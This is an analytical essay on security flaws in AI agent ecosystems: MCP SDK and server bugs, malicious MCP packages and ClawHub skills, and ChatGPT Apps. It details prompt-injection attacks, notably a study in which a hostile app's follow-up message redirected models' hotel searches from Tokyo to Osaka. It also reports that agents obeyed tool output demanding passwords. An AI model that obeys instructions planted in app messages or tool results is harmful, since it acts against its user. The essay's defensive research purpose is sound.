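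Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding assistant Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans. This mode reduces the number of approval prompts, so the change is indirect evidence that Anthropic did not expect users to examine every prompt. It may also mean that Anthropic trusts its automatic checks more than it trusts tired users, which could be correct. Either way, the change makes it harder to argue that the user approved each action.

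The argument hardly applies to the Microsoft and OpenAI cases in the table, because users had no prompt to approve. EchoLeak sent data out when the browser loaded an image, which is not a tool call, and Deep Research opened the attacker's address without a confirmation prompt. Google responded to the calendar attacks by adding confirmations, so it evidently thinks they help. Nassi and colleagues also recommend confirmations for actions that follow from outside data, but warn that most users are not security experts and that a vendor cannot rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses. Requiring confirmation only for those actions would produce fewer prompts than requiring it every time, and the remaining prompts would be more worth reading.

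### Demonstrations and thefts

None of the cases in this section is a confirmed data theft. Nassi and colleagues attacked their own accounts, and Invariant Labs attacked a system it had built itself. Zenity describes the 2026 attack on ChatGPT's agent builder through proof-of-concept scenarios. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen ShadowLeak used in real attacks (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). In its statement for the same article, OpenAI did not say whether ShadowLeak had been used in attacks.

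Later accounts can blur the difference between demonstrations and real attacks. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, include attacks on private GitHub repositories among "recent incidents", and the description matches Invariant Labs' demonstration. They also write that attackers are exploiting web agents to get into people's bank accounts. If that refers to real customers, it would be much more serious than anything above, but their introduction gives no victims, dates or losses. In the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper, "real-world" describes the product, which real companies were using, and not an attack on any of them.

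The lack of confirmed victims is only moderately reassuring. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and could search its records once it knew what to look for, but Radware presumably could not search OpenAI's. The victim of such an attack may see a normal answer or a broken image, and the victim's employer may see nothing, so few thefts would come to light unless the vendor looked for them and published the result. On the other hand, Radware, Zenity, LayerX and Invariant Labs all sell or sold protection against attacks like the ones they found, so they had a commercial reason to publicise any real victim they knew of.

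## 2025 to 2026: flaws in shared code, registries and credentials

Besides the protocol, many competing assistants share official SDKs, servers and catalogues, so one programming mistake can end up in several companies' products. This risk exists even when servers do not share a context. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 MCP clients from public marketplaces and found that 276 could connect to only one server at a time. One company's server could not interfere with another's in these clients, but a flaw in the SDK would still affect them.

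The remedies differ too. A calendar tool has to pass on text that strangers wrote, and nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in that text. By contrast, if a library fails to check a file path, a programmer can add the check, and the code will then apply it every time.

### Ordinary bugs in MCP software

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched records from January 2025 to February 2026 in the CVE database, a public catalogue that gives each reported software flaw a number. The search retrieved 119 records, but "MCP" also has meanings in chip design and healthcare, and only 24 were confirmed flaws in Model Context Protocol software. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. In 18 of the 24, the main cause was that the software used an input without checking it properly. The database rated 21 of the 24 high or critical,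 but researchers have more reason to report serious flaws than trivial ones, so these ratings are not a guide to the average bug.

Anthropic's own server for Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, had three critical flaws. One let a request reach outside the single repository the owner had restricted the server to. Another let a carefully written input run commands on the server's computer, and He and colleagues point out that an attacker could supply that input through prompt injection. Anthropic fixed these two flaws in version 2025.12.17. Hostile text can still mislead the model, but the server no longer turns the model's input into a command.

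Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's reference servers as educational examples that are not ready for production use, but some developers may have trusted the Git server because it was official.

Flaws in an SDK can spread further, to the software built with it. The official TypeScript SDK lacked protection against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a malicious website changes the network address behind its name. The visitor's browser then treats an MCP server on the visitor's computer as part of that website, so the page can send requests to the server.

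None of these weaknesses is unique to AI. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security notices that mentioned language-model software and found no new type of coding error. But in a sample of 100 notices, they classed 18 as involving prompt injection, which the standard categories of coding error do not record. Fixing the code in those cases would close one route of attack, but the model would still be as easy to mislead as before.

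### The dispute over starting local servers

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It claimed that MCP had a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in the way the official SDKs start local servers.

To start a local server, an application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it. Normally the application's developer writes the command in advance, but some applications let users enter their own on a settings page. If such an application runs on a company's web server, a user can run any program there. If the command does not start an MCP server, the application reports an error, but only after the command has run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

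OX Security ran commands on six live platforms. One belonged to Letta AI, whose settings page offered only remote servers. OX changed the page's request to specify a local server, and Letta's production server ran OX's command. An attacker could run commands on LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, without logging in.

The published figures measure quite different things.

| OX's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
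|---|---|---|
| 10 high or critical CVEs | Flaws in products that use MCP, nine rated critical and one high | OX's list gives two products the same CVE number, and none of the entries is for an official SDK |
| More than 150 million downloads | Downloads of software that OX considers affected | How many people use it, and how many applications let outsiders choose the command |
| More than 7,000 servers | Servers that anyone can reach over the internet | How many of them OX tested by running a command |
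| Up to 200,000 instances | An estimate of all vulnerable installations | How many of them an attacker could reach |

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives the number of public servers as 7,374 and describes them as confirmed vulnerable, whereas OX Security calls them "publicly accessible". At publication, OX listed three of the ten products as patched.

OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that local servers were supposed to work this way and that the design was "a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose software also starts local servers, gave similar answers. They have a good argument, because the function is meant to start programs. If a developer lets strangers choose which program it starts, the mistake is in the developer's application.

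In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic also said the attack was not a valid vulnerability because it needed the user's explicit permission to change a file. That is reasonable for a code editor that asks before changing its list of servers, but it does not cover LangFlow, where an outsider could reach the settings without the owner doing anything.

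The reply also fits poorly with OX's attack on Windsurf, another AI code editor. The victim copies a prompt from the attacker's website, and Windsurf then fetches different text from the same site. That text leads the agent to add a local server to Windsurf's settings, and the editor starts the server at once without showing the user the change. The prompt injection succeeds because of an ordinary software flaw, and Windsurf could block this attack by asking the user before it starts a new server.

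OX argued that no one could expect tens of thousands of developers to each discover the danger. It suggested that the SDKs accept only commands from a list the developer had approved, or at least require the developer to switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. OX's own work shows that a simple list can be bypassed. The agent-building tool Flowise already allowed only certain commands, but OX got around this by passing a forbidden command to a permitted one as an input. The warning setting would have been easy to add and would have made the risk visible to anyone reviewing the code, though some developers would have switched it on without much thought.

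On balance, OX was right that the official SDKs could have made this mistake harder to make. The danger depends on how many applications let outsiders choose the command, which nobody has counted, so OX's headline numbers are a poor measure of it.

ITPro reported that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, but still held developers responsible for securing their code. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project had a similar policy, which warned that a local server may have the same privileges as the application that starts it and that the connection between them "is not a sandbox". These warnings are useful to developers, but they do not change how the SDK handles commands.

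### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and three others

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Many companies have internal systems that trust any request from inside the network. If an MCP server fetches whatever address the model supplies, anyone who can influence the model can use that server to reach those systems.

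On 6 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed this flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher whose internet draft criticised MCP's specification for lacking security requirements, had reported the flaw in all five cases. He said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

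Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. The fix checks the destination of each request against lists of allowed and blocked addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, and by Mohiuddin's account only one checked the address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come from Amazon's code.

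Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. The cases show that teams can make the same mistake even when they write their code separately, but not how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it. CloudTweaks (2026) reports that BlueRock Security found a similar exposure in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, but cautions that the figure applies to one pattern in one collection of servers.

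Request forgery is also much older than MCP, and Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* recommends familiar remedies such as checking destinations and dividing up the network. MCP probably makes the flaw more common because so many of its servers are built to fetch data, and untrusted text may influence which address the model gives them.

Billieres claims in *MCP Security Research* that a similar flaw in shared code could let a malicious server make a client fetch any address during login. The flaw reportedly affected the Python and TypeScript SDKs, Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Fixing the two SDKs would protect every client that installed the new versions, whereas five organisations each had to fix the October flaw separately.

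### A package that copied every email

In September 2025, the security company Koi found what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, was on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and copied an official server for the email service Postmark. Version 1.0.16 secretly sent the publisher a copy of every email that an assistant sent through it.

The publisher had released fifteen clean versions before the malicious one, according to SC Media. In *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the publisher built this apparent track record in only two days.

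In Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment, the attacker's address appeared in the model's call to the email tool, where an attentive user could have seen it. With postmark-mcp, the model wrote the correct address, and any approval dialog would have shown only that address, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Separating the tools' text in the model's context would not have helped either, because the user had deliberately given this server the email to send.

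Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week, but not every download means a victim. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the publisher deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but anyone who already had the package still had to remove it.

### What a directory review can miss

Some public directories barely check what they list. OX Security says that nine of the eleven MCP registries it tried accepted its malicious test entry. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries for their marketplace survey and discarded more than half as placeholders, abandoned prototypes or otherwise of little value.

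Even a careful review covers only what a server did on the day it was tested. For a local server, a directory can approve one exact version of the code, and a cautious user can refuse to install any other. But a remote server's operator can change the code after approval without changing any tool description. A directory could retest the server periodically, but a dishonest operator might recognise the reviewer's account and make the server behave well for that account.

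Harmless servers change too. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that a live server may differ substantially from its registry entry because the operator runs another version or has configured it differently. In his tests of public servers in July 2026, 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Some may have been experiments that nobody relied on, but a directory whose entries change this quickly would need constant rechecking.

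### Agent Skills

An Agent Skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. Agents from several vendors support the format. A skill for expense claims might explain a company's rules and include a script that fills in the form. The agent reads the instructions into its context and can run the scripts with its own permissions.

A host can train or instruct its model to treat a tool result as information, but this does not work for skills, which are useful only if the agent follows their instructions. *SkillGate* (2026) adds that an agent loads an installed skill repeatedly, whereas a tool result belongs to one task, and concludes that the natural time to check a skill is before installation.

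OpenClaw is an AI agent that became very popular in the first half of 2026, and ClawHub is its public registry of skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts that Koi disclosed a campaign called ClawHavoc on 1 February, and that within days another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers gave their skills names like those of popular ones and inflated the download counts. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and keys to online services. Publishing on ClawHub had required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

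Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ widely. An audit cited in *SkillSieve* (2026) found 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%, of which 335 came from ClawHavoc. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April, or 0.9%. An earlier study of several registries confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.2%, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). The studies covered different registries at different times and used different standards of proof, so the lower percentages do not show that the problem shrank. A few prolific publishers can also change the rate considerably, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from a typical skill.

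*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 of these skills and concluded that most were ordinary supply-chain abuse, in which an attacker distributes harmful code through a source that people trust. A few relied more on the agent, including one that made the attacker's code run at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

Automated scanning misses some malicious skills and flags some legitimate ones. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. Its own detector raised 620 alarms across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate skills that download software or log in to remote services, as malicious skills also do. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that their results differed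 on 23,702, or 38%. A registry that blocked everything any scanner flagged could therefore block many legitimate skills.

Removal seems to work better, if slowly. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable on ClawHub, and 19 of those were labelled malicious. As with postmark-mcp, removing a skill from the registry leaves it on the computers where people have installed it.

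### Credentials and code in public servers

An MCP server often holds the credentials for the service behind it, such as a database password. If the server does not check who is calling, anyone who can reach it can use those credentials. This makes the server a confused deputy even when no language model is involved.

Several studies have tried to measure how well developers protect their servers. One of them, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), gathered known flaws from the CVE database and GitHub.

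| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 servers from six marketplaces, 2025 | 11.2% contain code that may use sensitive functions; developers had updated 40.9% within 90 days |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVE records, to February 2026 | 18 involve inadequate checks on inputs, and 4 involve inadequate access control |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | Published flaws in open-source servers, 2026 | 53 flaws in 45 servers |
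| Padilla | 414 live public servers, July 2026 | 91.8% did not use OAuth; 68 reportable flaws |

Only Padilla tested running servers. The 53 flaws come from public reports, so they cannot show what share of all servers has a flaw. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of servers had been inactive for more than a year, even though MCP was at most thirteen months old when they collected their data. Some of the projects may have existed before they added MCP, or the dates may be wrong.

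Padilla's 91.8% is easy to misread because a server that publishes weather forecasts needs no login, and a server without OAuth may use another kind of credential. The 414 may also include too many open servers, since those that require a login are harder for an outsider to test. More worryingly, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer with no access controls.

The evidence for individual flaws also varies. Padilla infers one case of request forgery from timing. When he asked a server to fetch the internal address where Amazon's cloud supplies credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but it doesn't show that anyone could have obtained the credentials.

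Shared code can expose credentials even when a server requires a login. Cato Networks (2025), another security vendor, described permissive default settings in an MCP SDK that could let a malicious website steal a developer's access token after one visit. The attacker could then act as that developer in every system that accepted the token.

### Monoculture and the speed of repair

Security researchers call software a monoculture when so many people run it that one flaw exposes them all. Guo and colleagues found monocultures among MCP servers. Servers written in Java, for instance, overwhelmingly depended on the Spring framework, which had a serious flaw before MCP existed.

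The October cases are evidence that diversity, the usual answer to a monoculture, may do little against a mistake that programmers tend to make independently. A well-tested function for fetching web addresses in the official SDKs might have spared all five organisations this mistake. Maintainers of shared code can also coordinate repairs. Under the Model Context Protocol policy of July 2026, the maintainers of each SDK should check whether a reported flaw affects the others, so that they can release their fixes together.

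The monoculture argument is stronger for default settings. OX found the same way of starting local servers in SDKs for several programming languages, so choosing a different language didn't protect developers. When maintainers don't regard a default as a flaw, as happened here, the developers of each product have to protect against it themselves.

A change to the SDKs would protect software only after its developers adopted the new version, though OX claimed it would "instantly" protect everything that depends on them. In the marketplace survey, about six in ten servers had gone more than 90 days without an update. If those servers get SDK fixes only when their developers release a new version, many would remain vulnerable for months after the SDKs were fixed.

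Automatic updates would shorten that delay, but they deliver malicious changes as quickly as fixes. Staying on an early version of postmark-mcp would have protected a user from email theft, but staying on an early version of Anthropic's Git server would have left a user with its three critical flaws.

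## October 2025 to May 2026: apps that write into the conversation

On 6 October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which gave outside developers another way to put text into the model's context, besides tool descriptions and results. An app can have its own interface inside the chat, such as a map of hotel prices. While that interface is open, the app's code can send the model a message that the user did not type and the model did not request.

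### From tool results to interfaces

If a hotel search returns 200 results, the model can summarise them in text, but the user has to ask again to sort them by price, and again to hide those far from the station. An app shows the list as a small web page with buttons for sorting and filtering.

Developers build these apps with OpenAI's Apps SDK. An app is an MCP server that can also supply web pages, called widgets. When the model calls a tool that has a widget, ChatGPT displays the widget in the conversation. The widget can call its own server's tools, save its state, request more screen space or post a follow-up message to the model. OpenAI's *app security whitepaper* also describes apps without an interface, which work like ordinary connectors.

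Follow-up messages have legitimate uses. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), a security study of these apps, describes a language-learning app that asks the model for a practice sentence after each vocabulary quiz. A recipe app asks what the cook could substitute for an ingredient. Without follow-up messages, users would have to type these requests themselves.

Once a user connects an app, it is available in every chat. The model may call it whenever it seems relevant, even if the user has not added it to that conversation. Plugin users in 2023 chose up to three plugins per session, whereas the model can call an app that the user connected months ago and forgot.

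### A standard written by competitors

MCP-UI, an open-source project by Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, already let MCP servers supply interfaces, and companies such as Shopify and Hugging Face used it. It was incompatible with OpenAI's system, so a developer who wanted to support both had to maintain two versions.

In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project published a proposal for a common standard, MCP Apps. Protocol maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it with the creators of MCP-UI to prevent the kind of fragmentation that MCP had reduced for ordinary tools. The stable version is dated 26 January 2026, and it became the protocol's first official extension. According to the project, Claude, the open-source agent Goose and a test version of Microsoft's code editor VS Code supported it at launch, and ChatGPT was to follow that week. The project's guide later added Microsoft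 365 Copilot to the list.

MCP Apps is stronger evidence of convergence than the announcements of early 2025, because it drew on OpenAI's SDK and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic worked out its details together. In early 2025, OpenAI had adopted a protocol Anthropic had already finished. The evidence for Google is much weaker. The Decoder's *MCP Apps, the Model Context Protocol's first official extension* lists Google DeepMind among the companies that had signalled interest, which falls far short of support in Gemini.

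### A boundary around the app's code

An app's interface is a program by an outside developer that runs inside the assistant, so the standard puts strict limits on it. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, the specification of MCP Apps, set out roughly this sequence:

1. The server declares its web page in advance, and the tool's definition points to it. The host can inspect the page before anyone uses the tool.
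2. When the model calls the tool, the host loads the page in a sandboxed iframe, a restricted frame that displays one web page inside another.
3. The host gives the page the inputs and the result of the call.
4. The page and the host then exchange messages in the same format as the rest of MCP. The host can log all of them.

The page cannot read the rest of the chat window or the host's cookies and stored data. If the host is a web page, it must load the app through a frame from a different origin (roughly, a different web address), because browsers keep pages from different origins apart. The app can contact only the internet addresses its developer declared. If the developer declared none, the host must block all outside connections.

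These limits are reliable because they do not depend on the model's judgement. The browser will not give a hostile page the host's cookies, however persuasive the page's text is. An app can still send its own developer whatever it receives, since the developer can declare their own server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* accordingly claims only that the rule prevents leaks to undeclared servers.

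### No matching boundary around its text

MCP Apps also gives apps two functions for writing to the model. One posts a message to the conversation, and the model may respond at once. The other updates the model's context with text that the model reads on a later turn. The launch announcement describes the second as a way to "quietly update the model's context for later".

The specification treats this text very differently from the app's code:

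| | The app's code | The text it sends to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the host must do | Run it in a sandbox and block undeclared connections | Nothing in the rules for the two functions |
| What the host should do | Log the network limits it applies | Add the text to the context |
| What the host may do | Tighten the limits further | Ask the user before posting a message; show context updates to the user |
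| What stops misuse | The browser and the host | The model's training, and any checks the host chooses to add |

The standard therefore allows a host to give the model an app's text without asking the user or displaying the update. A host that asks the user and displays the update also conforms, so conformance alone is not enough to judge how safe a particular assistant is.

The message function has only one role, "user", and the specification recommends that the host preserve it. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy the user outranks tools, so text that would have the lowest rank in a tool's result could gain the user's authority when the app posts it as a message. This makes sense when someone presses a button marked "Find cheaper hotels", because the message expresses the user's wish. But the app's code can send the same message without a click, and the message format has no field to show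 whether the user clicked.

The host knows which frame sent each message, information that is usually missing for a stranger's calendar invitation. The host could label the text with the app's name before passing it to the model. A label would help only if the model reliably gave the text less authority, which again depends on training.

The launch announcement lists four layers of protection: the sandbox, advance inspection of pages, messages that can be logged, and optional user approval of tool calls made by an app. The sandbox keeps the app's code in its frame. Inspection covers the page but not text that the page later fetches from its server, and logs are mostly useful after an incident. User approval applies when the app itself calls a tool, but a hostile app may instead try to get the model to make the call.

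The guide to MCP Apps presents a version of this as an advantage. An app can request an outcome such as "schedule this meeting", and the host carries it out with tools the user has already connected, subject to the user's consent, so the app's developer doesn't need to write a calendar integration. A travel app would use the same path to get the assistant to add a false booking to the calendar as to add a real one.

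### How many apps use the follow-up function

Wang, Jha and Lin collected the whole public catalogue of ChatGPT Apps on 4 May 2026. It had grown from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888, with 369 added in March. Both totals include 32 connectors that OpenAI made, such as those for Gmail and Google Calendar, so the number of third-party apps rose from 90 to 856. The totals don't measure how many people had connected the apps.

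The researchers then wrote a program to search the widgets' code for the SDK's functions. It found at least one in 342 apps, and the follow-up message function in 75, at 198 places in the code. The researchers argue that OpenAI could not simply remove the follow-up message function, because that would break "a substantial fraction" of existing apps. The 75 apps are 8.4% of the catalogue, or 22% of the apps in which the program found any SDK function. That fraction seems modest, though these figures don't account for how much each app is used, and the program could parse only about three quarters of the widgets.

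Many apps assemble the message while running, often from text on their own servers, so a reviewer who reads the widget's code cannot know what the model will receive. For the same reason, the count of 75 is weak evidence about abuse. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found ordinary uses, but an app could send harmless text during the check and hostile text a week later.

They also found that the function accepted options missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gave an app's message the priority of a system instruction, above the user's messages. Another kept the app's message out of the visible chat. The researchers suspect the options exist for OpenAI's own apps, and none of the third-party code they could parse used them.

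### The channels that worked and those that failed

The follow-up function was one of several ways in which an app might influence the model. Wang, Jha and Lin tested ten on GPT 5.5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models at the time:

| Channel | Where the text went | Did it influence the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message, as documented | Into the context | Yes |
| Follow-up message with raised priority | Into the context as a system instruction | Yes |
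| Follow-up message with a further undocumented option | Into the message's metadata | No |
| Quotation placed above the user's text box | Into the context when the user pressed send | Yes |
| The widget's saved state | Into the widget's own storage | No |
| The widget's calls to its own tools | To OpenAI's servers; no sign that the model read it | No |
| Functions that ask the model for text directly | Nowhere, because the functions did not work | No |
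| Ordinary text in a tool's result | To the host, which removed it | No |
| Structured data in a tool's result | Into the context | No; the model resisted every version |
| The tool's description | Into the context | Yes |

The quotation channel works only if the user helps, but the user may do so unknowingly. ChatGPT displayed only the beginning of a long quotation but sent all of it, so a user could approve words that were not on the screen.

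The attempts failed for different reasons, and the failures deserve different amounts of trust. If the researchers traced it correctly, text in the widget's storage never reached the model, so no wording would have made a difference. However, *Function useUpdateModelContext*, from the documentation for the third-party library MCP Apps Kit, states that ChatGPT does expose saved state to the model. The structured data did reach the model, but the model did not follow the instructions in it. The researchers tried a limited set of wordings on one model, so other wordings or models might give a different result.

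Attacks through ordinary text in a tool's result failed, which is surprising because hostile text in results had worked in many earlier attacks. The researchers report that the host removed this text for tools with widgets, but a few lines later they attribute the failure to the model's training. The first explanation seems more likely, because their table does not record the text reaching the context. If so, ChatGPT departed from the MCP Apps specification, which advises putting text for the model in the ordinary part of a result and data for the interface in the structured part. A security reviewer who relied on the specification would then have checked the wrong field.

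### From Tokyo to Osaka

For their main experiment the researchers wrote two apps. One was a hostile guide to tourist attractions, and the other was an honest hotel search with a single tool, whose first input was the location. They connected both to their own ChatGPT accounts and started each test in a fresh chat. In the first style of attack, the conversation went as follows:

1. The user asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo, and the app returns a genuine list.
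2. The app's widget posts a follow-up message. It claims that the user really needs to go to Osaka, asks the model to use Osaka for any later hotel search, and tells it to reply with nothing but a pleasant closing phrase.
3. Nothing else happens until the user asks for a hotel.
4. The model calls the hotel app and gives Osaka as the location. The hotel app correctly returns hotels in Osaka.

In the second style, the message told the model to call the hotel app immediately, and the model did so even though the user had not asked for a hotel. The researchers expect users to notice this sooner. An immediate call could also do harm sooner, for example if the app can confirm bookings or send messages.

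Both styles worked on all six models the researchers tested, which were o3 and five models from GPT 5.2 to GPT 5.5. Neither style needed the undocumented options. GPT 5.2 Thinking required different wording because it treated the app's message as coming from the user, so the researchers rephrased the message as a traveller correcting a mistake, and the model accepted it. This was the clearest example of the weakness in the role system, since the app had written as the user and the model could not check who had written the message.

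Wang, Jha and Lin call the attack cross-app context poisoning. One app places text in the shared context, where it stays and later changes how the model uses another app. When they tried having one app call another app's tool directly by name, ChatGPT returned an error every time. The attractions app had no permission to use the hotel app, but it could add text to the context of a model that did, which makes the model a confused deputy.

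### How much the experiment proves

The results table marks successful attacks with ticks but gives no success rates. The researchers ran "multiple" chats for each model and style, but they do not report how many they ran or how many failed. A tick could therefore mean that an attack works nearly always or only occasionally. The ticks do show that the attack was possible on each of the six models.

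The researchers did not submit either app to OpenAI's store review, because they did not want to expose real users. They doubt that the review would have caught the attractions app, because OpenAI had published no detailed security criteria, the call looks the same in legitimate and malicious apps, and a developer can change the text after approval. These are good reasons to think that reading the code would not be enough. But OpenAI may also test apps in use or monitor their messages later. The researchers could examine only the code that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser, so they could not see any protection on OpenAI's servers that failed to stop their own two apps but might have stopped a published one.

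It is also unclear how much of the basic attack the user can see. In one table the researchers list the documented follow-up message as visible in the chat, but elsewhere they describe the closing phrase as the only visible trace. If the full message appears, the user can read the instruction about Osaka before asking for a hotel. An attacker could avoid this by using the undocumented option. With either option, a traveller who wanted Tokyo would probably notice a page of hotels in Osaka. Changes to a price limit or a preferred hotel chain would be harder to spot, but the researchers did not test them.

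The paper's new contributions are a hostile app that writes into the conversation through a function the platform provides for that purpose, and a test of this attack on a range of current models. The paper also claims to be the first to document a confused-deputy attack on a commercial assistant with several apps, which is open to question because of Rehberger's cross-plugin attacks of 2023. The attack's persistence is not new, since poisoned tool descriptions also persisted.

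The researchers leave four further dangers to future work: false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, theft of other apps' data through a summary, fake messages from OpenAI, and sabotage of a competitor's app. Sabotage looks the most plausible on their evidence, because a message that can change the city in a hotel search could probably also carry an instruction to avoid that hotel app. A false memory would be worse because it could remain after the user removes the app, but planting one depends on how ChatGPT selects what to remember.

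### Out of scope

The researchers reported the follow-up function and its undocumented options to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. After a review, OpenAI classified the report as out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The researchers said the programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. An attack that steals data could have qualified, but theirs only redirected a search.

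OpenAI's position on the documented function has some merit, because the function worked as designed and no small repair would stop a model from treating what it reads as true. That reasoning does not cover the undocumented options. If any outside app can give its messages the rank of a system instruction, the fault lies in the software that accepts the option, and a programmer can remove that option. OpenAI could have fixed the software even if it decided that the report did not qualify under the bounty programme's rules.

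It had not done so by May 2026, when the researchers could still use the function and all the undocumented options. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change since, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

Two developer reports suggest that the related MCP Apps functions were unreliable in ChatGPT. In *MCP App updateModelContext silently dropped for live-rendered iframes (works after page refresh)* (2026), a developer reported in April that ChatGPT accepted context updates but did not pass them to the model until the user reloaded the page. In another forum report, *Bug*, a developer found that an app's message appeared in the chat but did not lead to tool calls, whereas the same words did when the user typed them. That behaviour would hinder the second style of attack, which needs the message to trigger a call by itself, but it might not hinder the first, which waits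 for the user to ask for a hotel. Each is a single report of a malfunction, and neither is evidence that OpenAI meant to close a security gap.

Wang, Jha and Lin suggest three quick improvements. OpenAI could remove the undocumented options without breaking anything it had promised developers. It could show every message from an app under that app's name. It could also ask the user to confirm when the model calls one app just after another has written to the context. This prompt would also interrupt legitimate tasks, such as planning a trip with a flight app and then a calendar, so its value depends on how often people would read it. They propose a separate context for each app as a lasting fix, but concede that a model would still have to judge the text passing between them.

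### Are Claude, Copilot and Gemini exposed too?

The researchers expect the problem to recur because Google and Anthropic are converging on similar designs, but they tested neither company's assistant. Claude's support for MCP Apps partly backs this expectation, because the published standard includes one function for posting messages and another for updating the context. Microsoft 365 Copilot also supports MCP Apps. But a host can ask for consent, display the text or refuse it, and its model may be better or worse at ignoring a false correction. The evidence for Gemini is much weaker, because it is only a statement of interest in the standard.

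No one seems to have published an experiment testing cross-app context poisoning on another MCP Apps host. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a test server with a tool for sending feedback. The tool returned a thank-you message followed by a demand for configuration files and database passwords, presented as a required step. Several commercial agents complied, but the paper's account of the test does not name them or give the number of attempts. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that frameworks for building agents pass tools' descriptions and responses to the model word for word, without checking them. That makes similar results on other assistants more likely, but a framework is not a finished product, and neither paper tested messages from an app's interface.

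Because hosts share the standard, a researcher could compare them directly by writing the attractions app and the hotel app once and running both in Claude, VS Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researcher should use the MCP Apps functions instead of OpenAI's, count every attempt, and record whether the host showed the user the app's message before the model acted on it.

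## 2024 to 2026: attempts to separate tools from one another

In 2026, Wang, Jha and Lin proposed giving each app in ChatGPT a separate context. The researchers who studied ChatGPT's plugin store in 2023 had already recommended something similar, and by March 2024 they had helped build a working version. Others kept the tools together but limited what untrusted text could cause, or added checks to the protocol. By October 2025 there were dozens of proposals, and Kim and colleagues counted 60 defence methods in their survey of research on agents.

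### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), first called SecGPT, describes an assistant made of a hub and several spokes. Each app runs in its own spoke, a separate process with its own language model and memory. The hub keeps the whole conversation and gives each spoke only the data it needs. Ordinary code carries messages between the hub and the spokes, so the wording of a message cannot change where it is sent.

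If the user asks the assistant to email a file from a cloud drive, the request goes through these steps:

1. The hub's planning model chooses the email app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. With the user's permission, the hub passes the request to the email spoke.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, without learning which app provides it.
4. The hub supplies a format for the request and the reply. The code on each side drops any message that does not fit.
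5. The hub forwards the request to the drive spoke and later returns the reply, asking the user each time.

The hub also compares each request with its own plan and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the request is unexpected.

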